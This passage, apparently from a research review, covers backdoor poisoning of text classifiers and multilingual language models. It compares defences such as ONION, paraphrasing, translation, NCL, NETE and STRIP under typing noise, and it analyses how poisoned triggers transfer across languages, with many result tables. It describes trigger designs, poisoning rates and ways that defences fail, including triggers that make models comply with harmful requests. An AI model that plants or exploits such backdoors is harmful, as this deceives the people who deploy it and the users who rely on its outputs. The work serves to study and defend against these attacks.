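| Triggered inputs | Damage the trigger and lower the ASR without a defence | ASR after random changes to words and letters |
| All inputs or training examples, added by the defender | Remove or expose the trigger | ASR and clean accuracy, or the AUC of a detector |
| Training data, before the attack | Hide poisoned examples or resemble them | ASR and detection rates at one noise level |

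No published study appears to report a filter's false alarm rate at several controlled levels of typing errors. A company would need to know these rates before using a filter on its customers' messages.

### Typing errors in clean text

ONION removes each word of a text in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. If its language model gives the eight correctly spelt words in the negative review "the acting was fine but the plot was terible" a log probability of −4 each and "terible" −11, the review has a perplexity of 119. Removing "terible" lowers the perplexity to 55, so the word's suspicion score is 64. The correct spelling, with a log probability of −5, would score 6. The trigger "cf" in the same position, at −12, would score 78.

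A threshold of 10 keeps "terrible" but deletes the misspelling "terible". The classifier then receives "the acting was fine but the plot was" and may label the review positive, because "fine" is the only word of judgement left. If "positive" is the target label, such errors inflate the attack success rate, as deleted insults did in Yang and colleagues' tests on toxic comments.

The example assumes that misspellings raise perplexity. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) supports this, finding that typo corrections in software projects made the text more fluent on average, as measured by a language model. How many misspelt words ONION deletes depends on its threshold, which researchers set in different ways. Jin and colleagues tuned it on held-out examples with true labels, while *MSDT* (2022), another defence paper, describes a range from −100 to 0. At a threshold of 0, ONION would also delete the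 correctly spelt "terrible".

If typing errors cause many wrong deletions, ONION should reduce accuracy more on informal text than on edited text. Published results are mixed. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) found that ONION reduced clean accuracy on Wikipedia comments from 82.4% to 68.9%. *Text Laundering* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues) reports losses of only 2 to 5 points on film text and up to 3 points on news. But its smallest losses with a style trigger, 1.6 and 1.8 points, were on HS, a set of hate speech posts. The paper describes these posts as tweets, although the dataset usually known as HS comes from a web forum.

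Results differ even more between experiments on the same edited text. On SST-2, ONION lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 13 points in the Patronus tests and 39 points in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023). Implementation and threshold therefore seem to matter more than how carefully the text was written. The Wikipedia result is also harder to interpret because some comments were not in English and ONION's language model could not score them. These tables cannot isolate the effect of typing errors, but an experiment could do so by adding errors to 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in clean reviews and counting how many reviews a filter flags or changes at each level.

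### Typing errors in the trigger

Noise alone can also weaken a backdoor. Sagar and colleagues deleted one random letter from 30% of the words in each comment, skipping very common words. The ASR fell from 99.2% to 34.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 80.4%. They intended the deletions as a defence, but careless typing could disrupt a trigger in the same way.

The attack Sagar and colleagues tested works only if several ordinary words all appear in the text. If it used three trigger words, and each had a 30% chance of losing a letter, all three would survive in 0.7³ = 34% of comments, which is almost exactly the measured ASR. A one-word trigger would survive in 70% of comments, so the same deletions would probably have looked much less effective against it. When they altered a larger share of the words, the ASR fell as low as 10%.

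Character errors are more likely to damage a long trigger than a short one. If each character has a 10% chance of an error, "cf" survives intact 81% of the time, but an 18-character trigger such as "I watch this movie" survives only 15% of the time. A damaged sentence may still activate the backdoor, though, because the model can respond to the remaining words. *KALLIMA*, an attack paper by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), provides some related evidence. Word changes removed 18% of the rare-word triggers from their poisoned training text, and the ASR fell from 98.8% to 93.4%. Similar changes altered 47% of the sentence triggers, yet the ASR stayed at almost 100%. Chen and colleagues point out that a few poisoned examples are enough to plant the sentence backdoor, so this does not prove that damaged sentences work as triggers on their own.

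Syntactic and style triggers should tolerate typing errors better, since a missing letter leaves the order of the clauses unchanged, but they should be more vulnerable to rewording. In *NCL*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of changing text on BERT models trained on poisoned SST-2 data: ONION, round-trip translation (into another language and back), and a program that rewrites every sentence with a common syntactic structure.

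| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, round-trip translation | ASR, changed syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 32.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Sentence | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bible style | 90.1% | 82.0% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Syntax | 97.0% | 90.6% | 95.9% | 44.3% |

Changing the syntax cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the syntactic trigger by more than half but did not affect that of the rare-word trigger. Deleting improbable words had nearly the opposite effect. A fall in one trigger's ASR under one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of how a backdoor with a different trigger would respond.

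Outside text classification, *BadSkill* (2026), which studies add-on skills for software agents, also found that ASR fell gradually under surface changes and fell more with 10% typos. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), which studies language models trained to forget material, found that a backdoor still worked when its trigger was slightly reworded.

### Paraphrasing each input

If accidental changes can disable a trigger, a defender can try to do the same by deliberately changing every input. This defence needs no threshold and does not flag inputs, but it can damage clean text. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) states the underlying assumption that paraphrasing removes triggers but preserves the meaning of normal text.

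Sagar and colleagues replaced 30% of the words with dictionary synonyms, which reduced the ASR to 27.0%, or to 22.7% when each synonym had to be the same part of speech as the original word. Replacing the same share with BERT's predictions reduced it to 34.8%, perhaps because BERT sometimes predicted the trigger word again. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% in all three cases. The dictionary method can produce strange sentences. In one example, it changed "where you want to be" to "where you neediness to be".

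Text Laundering, the method of Jiang and colleagues, has a language model rewrite the whole input. It works in three steps:

1. The defender sends the text to ChatGPT with a short request for a paraphrase.
2. ChatGPT returns a new version.
3. The classifier reads only the new version.

Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate ChatGPT's paraphrases of 10,000 sentences from the internet. Companies that cannot send customers' text to an outside service could use this model instead. The table gives their results for BERT.

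| Trigger | Data | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, ChatGPT | ASR, GPT-2 | Clean accuracy: none / ChatGPT / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | AG News | 100% | 51.2% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 94.5% / 91.2% / 88.1% |
| "cf" | SST-2 | 100% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 94.7% / 91.8% / 85.2% |
| "cf" | MR (film reviews) | 100% | 48.2% | 17.1% | 24.8% | 83.4% / 85.9% / 80.9% |
| Bible style | AG News | 89.7% | 84.5% | 37.1% | 65.7% | 91.3% / 87.4% / 80.6% |
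| Bible style | SST-2 | 86.7% | 85.2% | 50.3% | 62.6% | 87.4% / 85.4% / 84.5% |
| Bible style | HS (hate speech) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 36.3% | 57.7% | 93.1% / 86.1% / 84.2% |

ChatGPT seems to have removed "cf" from most inputs. On SST-2, the remaining ASR of 11.8% is close to the 8.2% of clean sentences that the classifier got wrong after paraphrasing, so ordinary errors may account for much of it. GPT-2 did almost as well against "cf" but caused a larger drop in accuracy, of over 9 points on SST-2.

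The style results are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues did not test defences against the style attack on HS because its corrected strength there, the difference between a poisoned and a clean model, was only about 1%. Almost any classifier would make the same errors on the rewritten posts. The fall in ASR from 90.1% to 36.3% therefore probably shows that ChatGPT made the posts readable again, which is useful but does not remove a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the ASR stayed highest on SST-2 because the style of sentence fragments is hard to change by paraphrasing.

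The accuracy figures for the style attack also appear to come from only about 100 clean texts per dataset, since the percentages for paraphrased text match whole numbers of texts out of 101 or 103. ChatGPT's loss of 7 points on HS would then be seven posts. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the loss was one point.

Paraphrasing may handle misspelt clean text better than ONION does, because a good paraphraser can turn "terible" into "terrible". Jiang and colleagues tested a similar case, an attack that alters letters to fool an unpoisoned classifier. BERT classified only 17% of the altered SST-2 sentences correctly. It classified 85% correctly after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, and 67% after GPT-2 had. The misspellings were chosen to cause errors, so ordinary typos should do less harm.

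Paraphrasing inputs with ChatGPT still has two practical problems. ChatGPT may refuse some inputs under its provider's content rules, including the kind of text a hate speech filter has to process. Paraphrasing also tends to make text more formal. Jiang and colleagues note that this can move the input further from the classifier's training data, so a defence against noise can itself cause a small domain shift.

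### Round-trip translation

Translation is an older way to paraphrase text, and its results vary more than those of ChatGPT:

| Experiment | Data | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagar and colleagues, through German | Wikipedia comments | 99.2% → 43.4% | 82.4% → 79.9% |
| *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, through French | SST-2 | 100% → 42.2% | 95.3% → 85.8% |
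| The same, through French | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 100% → 22.5% | 84.3% → 79.2% |
| Zhai and colleagues, rare word | SST-2 | 100% → 99.9% | 91.4% → 91.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, rare word | AG News | 97.1% → 95.1% | 93.2% → 92.6% |

The number of trigger words may explain part of the difference. If the attack on Wikipedia comments needed three words, an ASR of 43.4% would mean that each word had about a 76% chance of surviving translation, so an attack that needed only one such word would still have an ASR of around 76%. Translation systems may also copy a string they do not recognise, such as "cf", into the other language and back. This would fit the results of Zhai and colleagues, who found almost no change in accuracy or ASR. The experiment through French used a system that produces more varied translations, which removed more triggers and did more damage to clean text.

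A fluent trigger is likely to survive translation. In the table of trigger types above, the sentence trigger had an ASR of 100% after translation. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025), which studied harmful answers rather than class labels, found that triggers made by paraphrasing the whole prompt were also more stable when the input changed.

Translation can itself be the trigger. Translation systems trained largely on news and Wikipedia tend to produce formal sentences, and Cheng and colleagues list an attack that uses this formality as its trigger. Chen and colleagues measured formality with a score that averaged 0.84 for translated SST-2 sentences and 0.18 for the originals. Backdoors that responded to translated text had an ASR of 81% on SST-2, 92% on offensive tweets and 79% on AG News when the poisoned examples had false labels. When the labels were true, the ASR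 on AG News was 33%, perhaps because news is already formal. These experiments lacked the control that Shen and colleagues recommend, so translation itself may have caused some of the errors.

If a company translates every input as a defence, such a backdoor would make that defence worse than none. The translation step would add the trigger to ordinary reviews, and the classifier would label many negative ones positive without any action by the attacker. The company could detect this by comparing the classifier's labels for clean reviews before and after translation. More reviews would be labelled positive after translation, which a simple loss of accuracy would not necessarily cause.

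*Probe before You Talk* describes a way to detect backdoor triggers using translation. The defender translates a prompt into German and back, gives both versions to the model and measures how much the answer changes. If translation removes the trigger, the answer should change sharply. But the answer to a clean prompt can also change if translation loses an important word, and a trigger that survives translation will produce no change.

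### Rewriting the training data and NCL

A defender who still has the training data can paraphrase it before training. In the experiment that translated text through French, this worked better than paraphrasing inputs at test time. The ASR was 35.2% on SST-2 and 13.4% on MNLI, and clean accuracy was two or three points higher. But this was a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds triggers only to examples already in the target class, so the poisoned examples had correct labels.

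In the more common attack, rewriting the text leaves the false label in place. If a paraphraser removes the trigger "cf" from a negative review labelled "positive", the review no longer helps to install the backdoor, but it still trains the classifier to label negative text as positive.

Noise-augmented contrastive learning, or NCL, tries to correct these labels as well. Zhai and colleagues assumed that the defender controls training but has no trusted data. Their method has four steps:

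1. A paraphrasing model writes three new versions of every training example.
2. The defender trains a first model on the original data, backdoor included.
3. This model labels the three versions, and a majority vote replaces the original label. If paraphrasing has broken the trigger, the vote should restore the true label.
4. The defender trains a new model on the originals and the paraphrases together.

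The last step minimises the loss

(α × L_versions + β × L_classes + γ × L_labels) ÷ √(α + β + γ)

L_versions is small when the model represents an example and its paraphrases in similar ways. Minimising it trains the model to ignore the trigger when only some versions contain it. L_classes draws together the representations of examples with the same label, and L_labels is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. Zhai and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, then raised α as far as they could without losing more than 1% of accuracy on validation data.

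| Trigger on SST-2 | ASR before and after NCL | Clean accuracy before and after NCL |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 48.3% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Sentence | 99.7% → 20.7% | 90.9% → 90.1% |
| Bible style | 90.1% → 70.5% | 89.6% → 90.2% |
| Syntax | 97.0% → 83.8% | 90.3% → 90.0% |

On AG News, NCL lowered the ASR by 52 points on average. Its result against the sentence trigger is notable because ONION, translation and changed syntax all failed against that trigger. For Bible style, the ASR after NCL was 70.5%, which is lower than the 80% of such sentences that Shen and colleagues' clean BERT assigned to the target label. The two experiments used different models and different rewritten sentences, but little of the Bible-style backdoor may remain after NCL.

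When Zhai and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data without the label correction or the special loss, the ASR for the rare-word trigger was still 100%. The original texts, with their triggers, were still in the training set. Label correction alone reduced the ASR to 69.9%, and the special loss alone reduced it to 81.1%.

Label correction also makes many mistakes. In the rare-word experiment, where the poisoning rate was 10%, it found 83% of the false labels but also changed about 10% of the correct ones. If the poisoning rate refers to the whole training set, it corrected 8.3% of all labels and introduced errors in 9%. For the syntactic trigger, with a poisoning rate of 20%, it found 33% of the false labels and changed about 23% of the correct ones, so on the same assumption nearly three-quarters of its changes were errors. The final model was still accurate, so training seems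 to tolerate a good deal of label noise.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) applied rewriting to training data for language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers made a model comply with harmful requests. Averaged over five attacks and four models, the ASR was 74.6% without a defence and 41.0% after a plain paraphrase of the training data. It fell to 30.7% when the rewriting model was also given similar harmless examples as a guide. Part of this fall may come from removing the harmful content that the attacker wants to teach, which a model told to write safely can do whether or not it removes the trigger. Rewriting cannot protect a text classifier in this way, because it does not change a review's label.

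### NETE

NETE, a detector from September 2025, rewords text in order to measure it. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, designed it for defenders who have neither the poisoned classifier nor clean examples. A language model called T5 replaces about 10% of the words in a text, and the detector repeats this many times; results levelled off at around 50 versions. GPT-2 then estimates how probable each version is. The basic quantity is

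d = log p(text) − average log p(reworded versions)

Clean text is usually more probable than its altered versions, so d is large. A text with a trigger is already improbable, so altering it lowers its probability less. NETE divides d by a measure of how much the altered versions vary and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

NETE only flags text, so Peng and colleagues report its AUC and give no ASR or clean accuracy after defence. They compared it with ONION on tweets from OLID (28 words on average), Yelp reviews (176 words) and texts about COVID-19 (49 words).

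| Trigger | Tweets: NETE / ONION | Yelp: NETE / ONION | COVID-19: NETE / ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.72 |
| Sentence | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Formal style | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.62 |
| Poetry style | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.88 |
| Shakespeare style | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.80 |

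This table is better indirect evidence about noisy clean text than ONION's accuracy figures, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold. For rare-word triggers, both detectors did worst on tweets, where ONION was close to chance. Tweets contain many strange words without any attack, so one more is less conspicuous. Both detectors did best on tweets when the triggers were syntactic, so tweets were not harder in general.

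ONION's 0.37 for formal style is an unusual signal failure. A value below 0.5 means that ordinary tweets usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones, probably because formal rewriting removes the slang and misspellings that make ordinary tweets improbable.

Typing errors should weaken NETE for a similar reason. If a 20-word review has a log probability of −80 and its altered versions average −86, d is 6. A misspelling might lower the review's log probability by 6. Most of the altered versions would fall by the same amount, but T5 replaces the misspelt word in about 10% of them, so their average falls by only 5.4 and d shrinks to 5.4. With three such misspellings d falls to 4.2, and the review looks more like a triggered one. Peng and colleagues did not vary the number of typing errors, so this remains a prediction.

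They also tested a threshold chosen without clean text. They set it at the average score of 200 texts with rare-word triggers and applied it to other triggers, which gave detection results of 0.60 for sentence triggers, 0.86 for syntax triggers and 0.84 for style triggers. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, this threshold misses about half of the texts with rare-word triggers. It also doesn't control the false alarm rate, which would depend on the clean text.

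### Noise and wrong labels before poisoning

The remaining design adds noise to the training data before the attack. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *BackdoorMBTI*, a toolkit for testing attacks and defences on images, audio and text. For text, they trained BERT on SST-2 with a poisoning rate of 10%. They repeated each experiment with a character error rate of 10%, and again with 25% of the labels changed at random.

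The noise was added before the triggers, so it could not damage them. The attack success rate stayed above 95% in every case. Clean accuracy also hardly changed. With the rare-word trigger, it was 85.8% without noise and 86.0% with noise. Noise at the stated rate would put a mistake in about 41% of five-letter words, so the test sentences were probably much cleaner than the training sentences.

STRIP, which classifies many altered copies of an input, gave the most informative results. Yu and colleagues report its accuracy, its F1 score and the share of triggered texts it caught. The last column shows the false alarm rate that these figures imply.

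| Trigger | Condition | Triggered texts caught | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | No noise | 98.8% | 44% |
| | Noisy text | 13.0% | 31% |
| | Wrong labels | 100% | 36% |
| Sentence | No noise | 87.6% | 39% |
| | Noisy text | 88.2% | 37% |
| | Wrong labels | 100% | 32% |
| Syntax | No noise | 71.1% | 38% |
| | Noisy text | 71.8% | 33% |
| | Wrong labels | 99.9% | 37% |

With noisy text, STRIP flagged 31% of clean texts but only 13% of those with a rare-word trigger, which is worse than flagging texts at random. The backdoor's attack success rate was still 100%. Yu and colleagues do not explain why detection collapsed, and it did not collapse for the other two triggers, so the result needs repeating before anyone generalises from it. The 31% figure is also the closest available measurement of false alarms on misspelt text. It is lower than the rate of around 40% without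 noise, but only one noise level was tested, and a filter that flags so much clean text without noise is a poor baseline.

Yu and colleagues conclude that noise, especially in labels, helps defences. Across images, audio and text, average detection accuracy was 62.8% in normal conditions, 65.5% with noisy data and 68.2% with wrong labels. Only the increase with wrong labels was statistically significant. But accuracy is a misleading measure because about 90% of the texts were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would score about 90%. In the rare-word experiment, STRIP's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 63.4% while the share of triggers it caught fell from 98.8% to 13.0%.

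STRIP's improvement with wrong labels is more convincing for text, because it caught more triggered texts without a general rise in false alarms. Wrong labels may make a classifier less certain about clean text, while the trigger still reliably predicts the target label. STRIP uses this difference in certainty to detect triggered text.

Activation clustering, which groups training examples by the model's internal features, was no better than chance on text in any condition. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR of the word, sentence and syntactic triggers was between 18% and 28%, and neither kind of noise had a consistent effect.

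Wrong labels should do most harm to defences that, like WeDef, compare labels with the predictions of an independent classifier, but none of the seven defences in the toolkit does this. Suppose a training set of 10,000 reviews contains 500 poisoned examples, and 25% of the other labels are wrong. Even a perfect label checker would flag 2,875 reviews, of which only 17% would be poisoned. Discarding them all would remove the backdoor, but the number of ordinary mistakes among them would make it hard for a defender to tell whether an attack had taken place.

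## Experiments that poison one language and test the others

Suppose the film company trains one multilingual model on English and Spanish reviews, and an attacker has altered only the English ones. Researchers test whether such a backdoor also works in other languages by poisoning the training data in one language and measuring the ASR in each of the others.

An attacker can put the same trigger string, such as "cf", into a Spanish review, or translate the trigger, so that Dai and Chen's "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" becomes "Vi esta película en 3D el fin de semana pasado". A translated trigger works only if the model connects the two strings by their meaning. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is a mixture of languages or the language itself.

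### Why transfer is possible

A multilingual model does not contain a separate classifier for each language. During pre-training it learns to represent words with similar meanings, such as "boring" and "aburrido", by similar lists of numbers. A classifier trained on English reviews can therefore often label Spanish ones, and a backdoor may spread in the same way. In a simplified model, the score for the target label is

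score = w · (m + l + t)

Here m is the meaning of the review, l its language, t the trigger and w the classifier's learned weights. If poisoning increases w · t, the trigger adds as much to the score of a Spanish review as to that of an English one. A translated trigger has a similar effect only if the model also gives the Spanish sentence a similar t.

A backdoor planted in one language may not transfer to others, because the poisoned data are consistent with more than one rule. If all the poisoned examples are in English, they fit "cf means positive" and "cf in an English review means positive" equally well. A large model can learn the narrower rule, and small details of training may determine which one it learns.

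*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides related evidence of a shared route. Researchers fine-tuned models with 3.35 billion parameters on insecure English text, and the resulting misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages they tested. It was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a shared "misalignment direction". The experiment used no trigger, so it shows only that behaviour learned in one language can spread unevenly to others.

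### One poisoned language in a toxicity classifier

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, tested the same-string case in a classification task. They fine-tuned three language models, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, to sort sentences into four levels of toxicity. The training set had 4,000 sentences in each of six languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. In each run they poisoned one language by adding a trigger word to neutral sentences and labelling them toxic.

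They altered 600, 800 or 1,000 sentences, which is 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of the whole training set but 15%, 20% or 25% of the training sentences in the poisoned language. The thirteen triggers included rare strings such as "cf" and ordinary words such as the German "uhr" (clock).

Their main table gives results for the trigger "Google" at a poisoning rate of 4.2%. The averages below are calculated from that table, separately for the poisoned language and the other five.

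| Model | Average ASR in the poisoned language | Average ASR in the other languages | Highest ASR in another language | Average for an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 76.3% | 0.8% | 3.2% (German to Portuguese) | 0.5% |
| Llama | 92.2% | 15.0% | 92.8% (Portuguese to German) | 0.5% |
| Gemma | 98.9% | 14.5% | 78.0% (Spanish to Portuguese) | 2.7% |

In Aya, the backdoor hardly left the poisoned language. The averages for the other two models hide large differences between pairs of languages, as the full results for Llama show:

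| Poisoned language | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Hindi | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| English | 94.6% | 12.2% | 57.2% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 68.2% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 98.4% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 23.0% |
| German | 2.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| Italian | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 71.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Hindi | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 1.0% |
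| Portuguese | 36.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% | 45.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 1.6% or less in half of the 30 pairs of poisoned and tested languages. Poisoning English or Portuguese accounts for almost nine-tenths of the transfer. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned a language other than Hindi, the ASR in Hindi was at most 2.2% in any of the three models. Poisoning Hindi had just as little effect on the other five languages.

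### How the published averages overstate transfer

In Beniwal and colleagues' results table, the average ASR in other languages was about a sixth of that in the poisoned language for Llama and Gemma, and about a hundredth for Aya. These results contradict their statement, beside the opening figure, that the cross-lingual effect is as strong as the monolingual one.

The paper's averages look higher because they include the poisoned language. For "Google" in Llama, the paper gives 29.5% when the poisoned language is Germanic, 30.8% when it is Romance and 15.9% when it is Hindi. These figures can be reproduced from the main table only by averaging over all six test languages. In such an average, a backdoor with an ASR of 100% in its own language and 0% in the other five would score 16.7%. Aya's averages of 13% to 15% are therefore what one would expect with no transfer.

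The paper also reports "cross-lingual transfer" across all thirteen triggers as 66.84% for Gemma, 54.26% for Llama and 41.41% for Aya. Each figure matches the sum of that model's three family averages. Dividing by three gives about 22%, 18% and 14%, which still include the poisoned language.

Some of the remaining transfer comes from classifiers that no longer worked. With the trigger "schuhe" (shoes), Gemma's clean accuracy was about 25% in every language, the same as random guessing among four classes. After poisoning in Italian at the highest rate, its ASR was between 74% and 82% in all six languages, including Italian. A model that calls most sentences toxic would produce the same numbers without any trigger, so these scores don't show that the backdoor transferred. These runs also raise the average for rare triggers, which Beniwal and colleagues put at 19.3%, compared with 16.6% for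 common ones. That gap is too small to show that rare triggers transfer better, and one of the strongest cases of transfer in Gemma involved "uhr", a common German word.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The "Google" backdoor lowered clean accuracy in the poisoned language by 8 to 23 points in Llama and Aya. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned Portuguese in Llama, for example, clean accuracy on Portuguese fell from 71.6% to 55.1%.

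Accuracy in Portuguese fell by 16.5 points, which is 165 more errors on a test set of 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic sentences. If all of these errors were non-toxic sentences that received the target label, the baseline flip rate would have risen by 33 points. The backdoor in Portuguese may therefore be weaker than its ASR of 99.8% suggests. When the backdoor transferred to German, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 63.9%, which is 16 more errors, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain the ASR of 92.8%.

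A company that measured accuracy separately for each language would notice the loss in Portuguese. If it checked only the average over all six languages, it would see a fall from 77.6% to 75.2%, and if it checked only German, it would see almost nothing. An attacker can also avoid most of the damage by altering fewer sentences. For the trigger "cf" in Aya, with Portuguese poisoned:

| Poisoning rate | ASR in Portuguese | Clean accuracy in Portuguese |
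|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 73.6% |
| 2.5% | 91.6% | 71.1% |
| 3.3% | 94.4% | 66.2% |
| 4.2% | 92.4% | 57.1% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoor was about as effective as at the highest, and accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Monitoring accuracy by language takes little effort, but it would probably miss a careful attacker.

The unpoisoned Gemma model is a poor control. Its accuracy on English was 64.8%, compared with 85.6% for the model poisoned in Spanish, so something other than poisoning must have differed between the two runs.

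### Different results in the two versions of the paper

An earlier version of the study, the February 2025 preprint *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025), reported cross-lingual transfer of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. Without the poisoned language, the averages are 66%, 11% and 1%, and Gemma's is still more than four times its average for "Google" in the November paper.

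The measurements did not change between the versions. The February table shows "cf" at a poisoning rate of 3.3%, and the same numbers reappear in the November appendix. The November paper gives more prominence to "Google" at 4.2%. One might conclude that "cf" transfers better than "Google", but Gemma's results for "cf" at all three rates suggest otherwise:

| Poisoning rate | Average ASR in the poisoned language | Average ASR in the other languages | English to Spanish |
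|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 96.0% | 57.8% | 99.8% |
| 3.3% | 97.5% | 66.4% | 97.4% |
| 4.2% | 89.2% | 13.8% | 0.8% |

At a poisoning rate of 4.2%, "cf" and "Google" have almost the same average in the other languages. Unexpectedly, transfer was much lower at 4.2% than at 3.3%, even though more examples were poisoned.

A large number of English examples may teach Gemma the narrower rule, that the trigger matters only in English. Chance or training settings could also be responsible. Beniwal and colleagues searched over learning rates that differed by a factor of ten and several batch sizes and numbers of epochs. If the chosen settings varied between runs, they could easily affect which rule a model learned. Only repeated runs with fixed settings would show how much of the change from 97.4% to 0.8% is due to the poisoning rate. Until then, neither 66% nor 14% is a reliable estimate of transfer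 in Gemma.

### Translated triggers in text generation

The main evidence on translated triggers comes from text generation rather than classification. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TUBA*, fine-tuned BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 5,000 instructions and answers in each of twelve languages. They added the sentence "I like this topic" to some of the instructions and replaced the corresponding answers with a fixed hateful sentence. At test time they translated the trigger into the language of each instruction.

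Poisoning 20% of the examples in one language (1.7% of the whole training set) produced an ASR of at least 99% in that language. The ASR in the other eleven languages averaged about 7.5%. As in Llama, a few pairs were much higher: Vietnamese to Portuguese reached 85.5%, and Chinese to English 74.3%.

Poisoning two languages had a far greater effect. When Portuguese and Vietnamese were both poisoned, He and colleagues report an average ASR of 71.3%, or 65.5% excluding those two languages. The ASR was above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, but 1.3% in Thai and zero in German.

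The number of poisoned examples does not explain this difference. In the preprint of *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) also poisoned only 5% of the examples in each of two languages, Spanish and Indonesian. That was half as many poisoned examples as in the one-language experiments, yet the average ASR over all twelve languages was above 40%. Even if ASR was 100% in both poisoned languages, it averaged at least 28% in the other ten. A likely reason is that a rule tied to one language no longer fits the data. The model can learn either two separate rules or a single rule based on the sentence's meaning, and only the latter carries over to other languages.

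The preprint also tests same-string triggers, which stayed in English whatever the language of the instruction. Their average ASR was above 95% for the hateful sentence, for refusals in English and for a third backdoor that inserts a brand name. This is about 35 points higher than with translated triggers, so translation does weaken a backdoor. These results do not show that a same-string trigger will usually reach 95% in other languages, because He and colleagues poisoned two languages and Beniwal and colleagues poisoned only one.

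### Languages absent from pre-training

He and colleagues attribute the weak results in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai to BLOOM's pre-training data, which does not include these languages. Their results with Spanish and Indonesian poisoned mostly support this. The table gives the average ASR over the unpoisoned languages in each group.

| Backdoored output | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese | German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai |
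|---|---|---|
| Fixed hateful sentence | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the user's language | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Brand name inserted | 99.1% | 1.2% |

A model with very poor German is unlikely to recognise a trigger translated into German. In one failed German attack, BLOOM's answer began with a nonsensical German sentence about liking to eat modern physics.

There are exceptions. The ASR in Russian reached 100% when Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned, and poisoning Russian alone produced an ASR of 70.2% in French. He and colleagues also tried making any instruction about sport the trigger. The ASR for the hateful sentence was then 98.5% in Japanese and 78.0% in German, compared with 8.0% and 0% when the trigger was a translated sentence. Sports texts may contain names and terms that are recognisable even in a language the model knows poorly. The comparison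 would be more convincing if figures for Japanese instructions on other topics showed that the model was responding to sport.

With the same sports trigger, the ASR for refusals written in Japanese was only 2.5%. The model seems able to recognise the topic in Japanese but unable to write a suitable refusal in it. A classifier outputs only a label, which is closer to the fixed sentence than to the refusal, so results for refusals in the user's language may underestimate the risk to a classifier in languages it knows poorly.

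### Pre-training share, language similarity and script

Beniwal and colleagues also attribute transfer mainly to each language's share of the pre-training data, but they infer this from the models' internal representations rather than from counts of training text. Their "Google" results do not fit a simple version of this explanation. Llama and Gemma were trained mostly on English, yet average transfer in Llama was higher from poisoning Portuguese than from poisoning English (49% against 30%), and in Gemma it was higher from poisoning Spanish than from poisoning English (45% against 9%).

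Similarity between languages cannot fully explain transfer either, because the distance between two languages in the shared space is the same in both directions, while transfer can differ widely. In Llama, transfer was 92.8% from Portuguese to German but 8.6% from German to Portuguese. In BLOOM, with the translated trigger, it was 82.2% from Japanese to Korean but 2.3% from Korean to Japanese.

The distances measured in Aya support the same conclusion. Among triggered sentences, the English and Italian ones were closest to each other, but the ASR for "cf" between the two languages never exceeded 1.2% in either direction. Closeness in the shared space may make transfer possible, but it is not sufficient.

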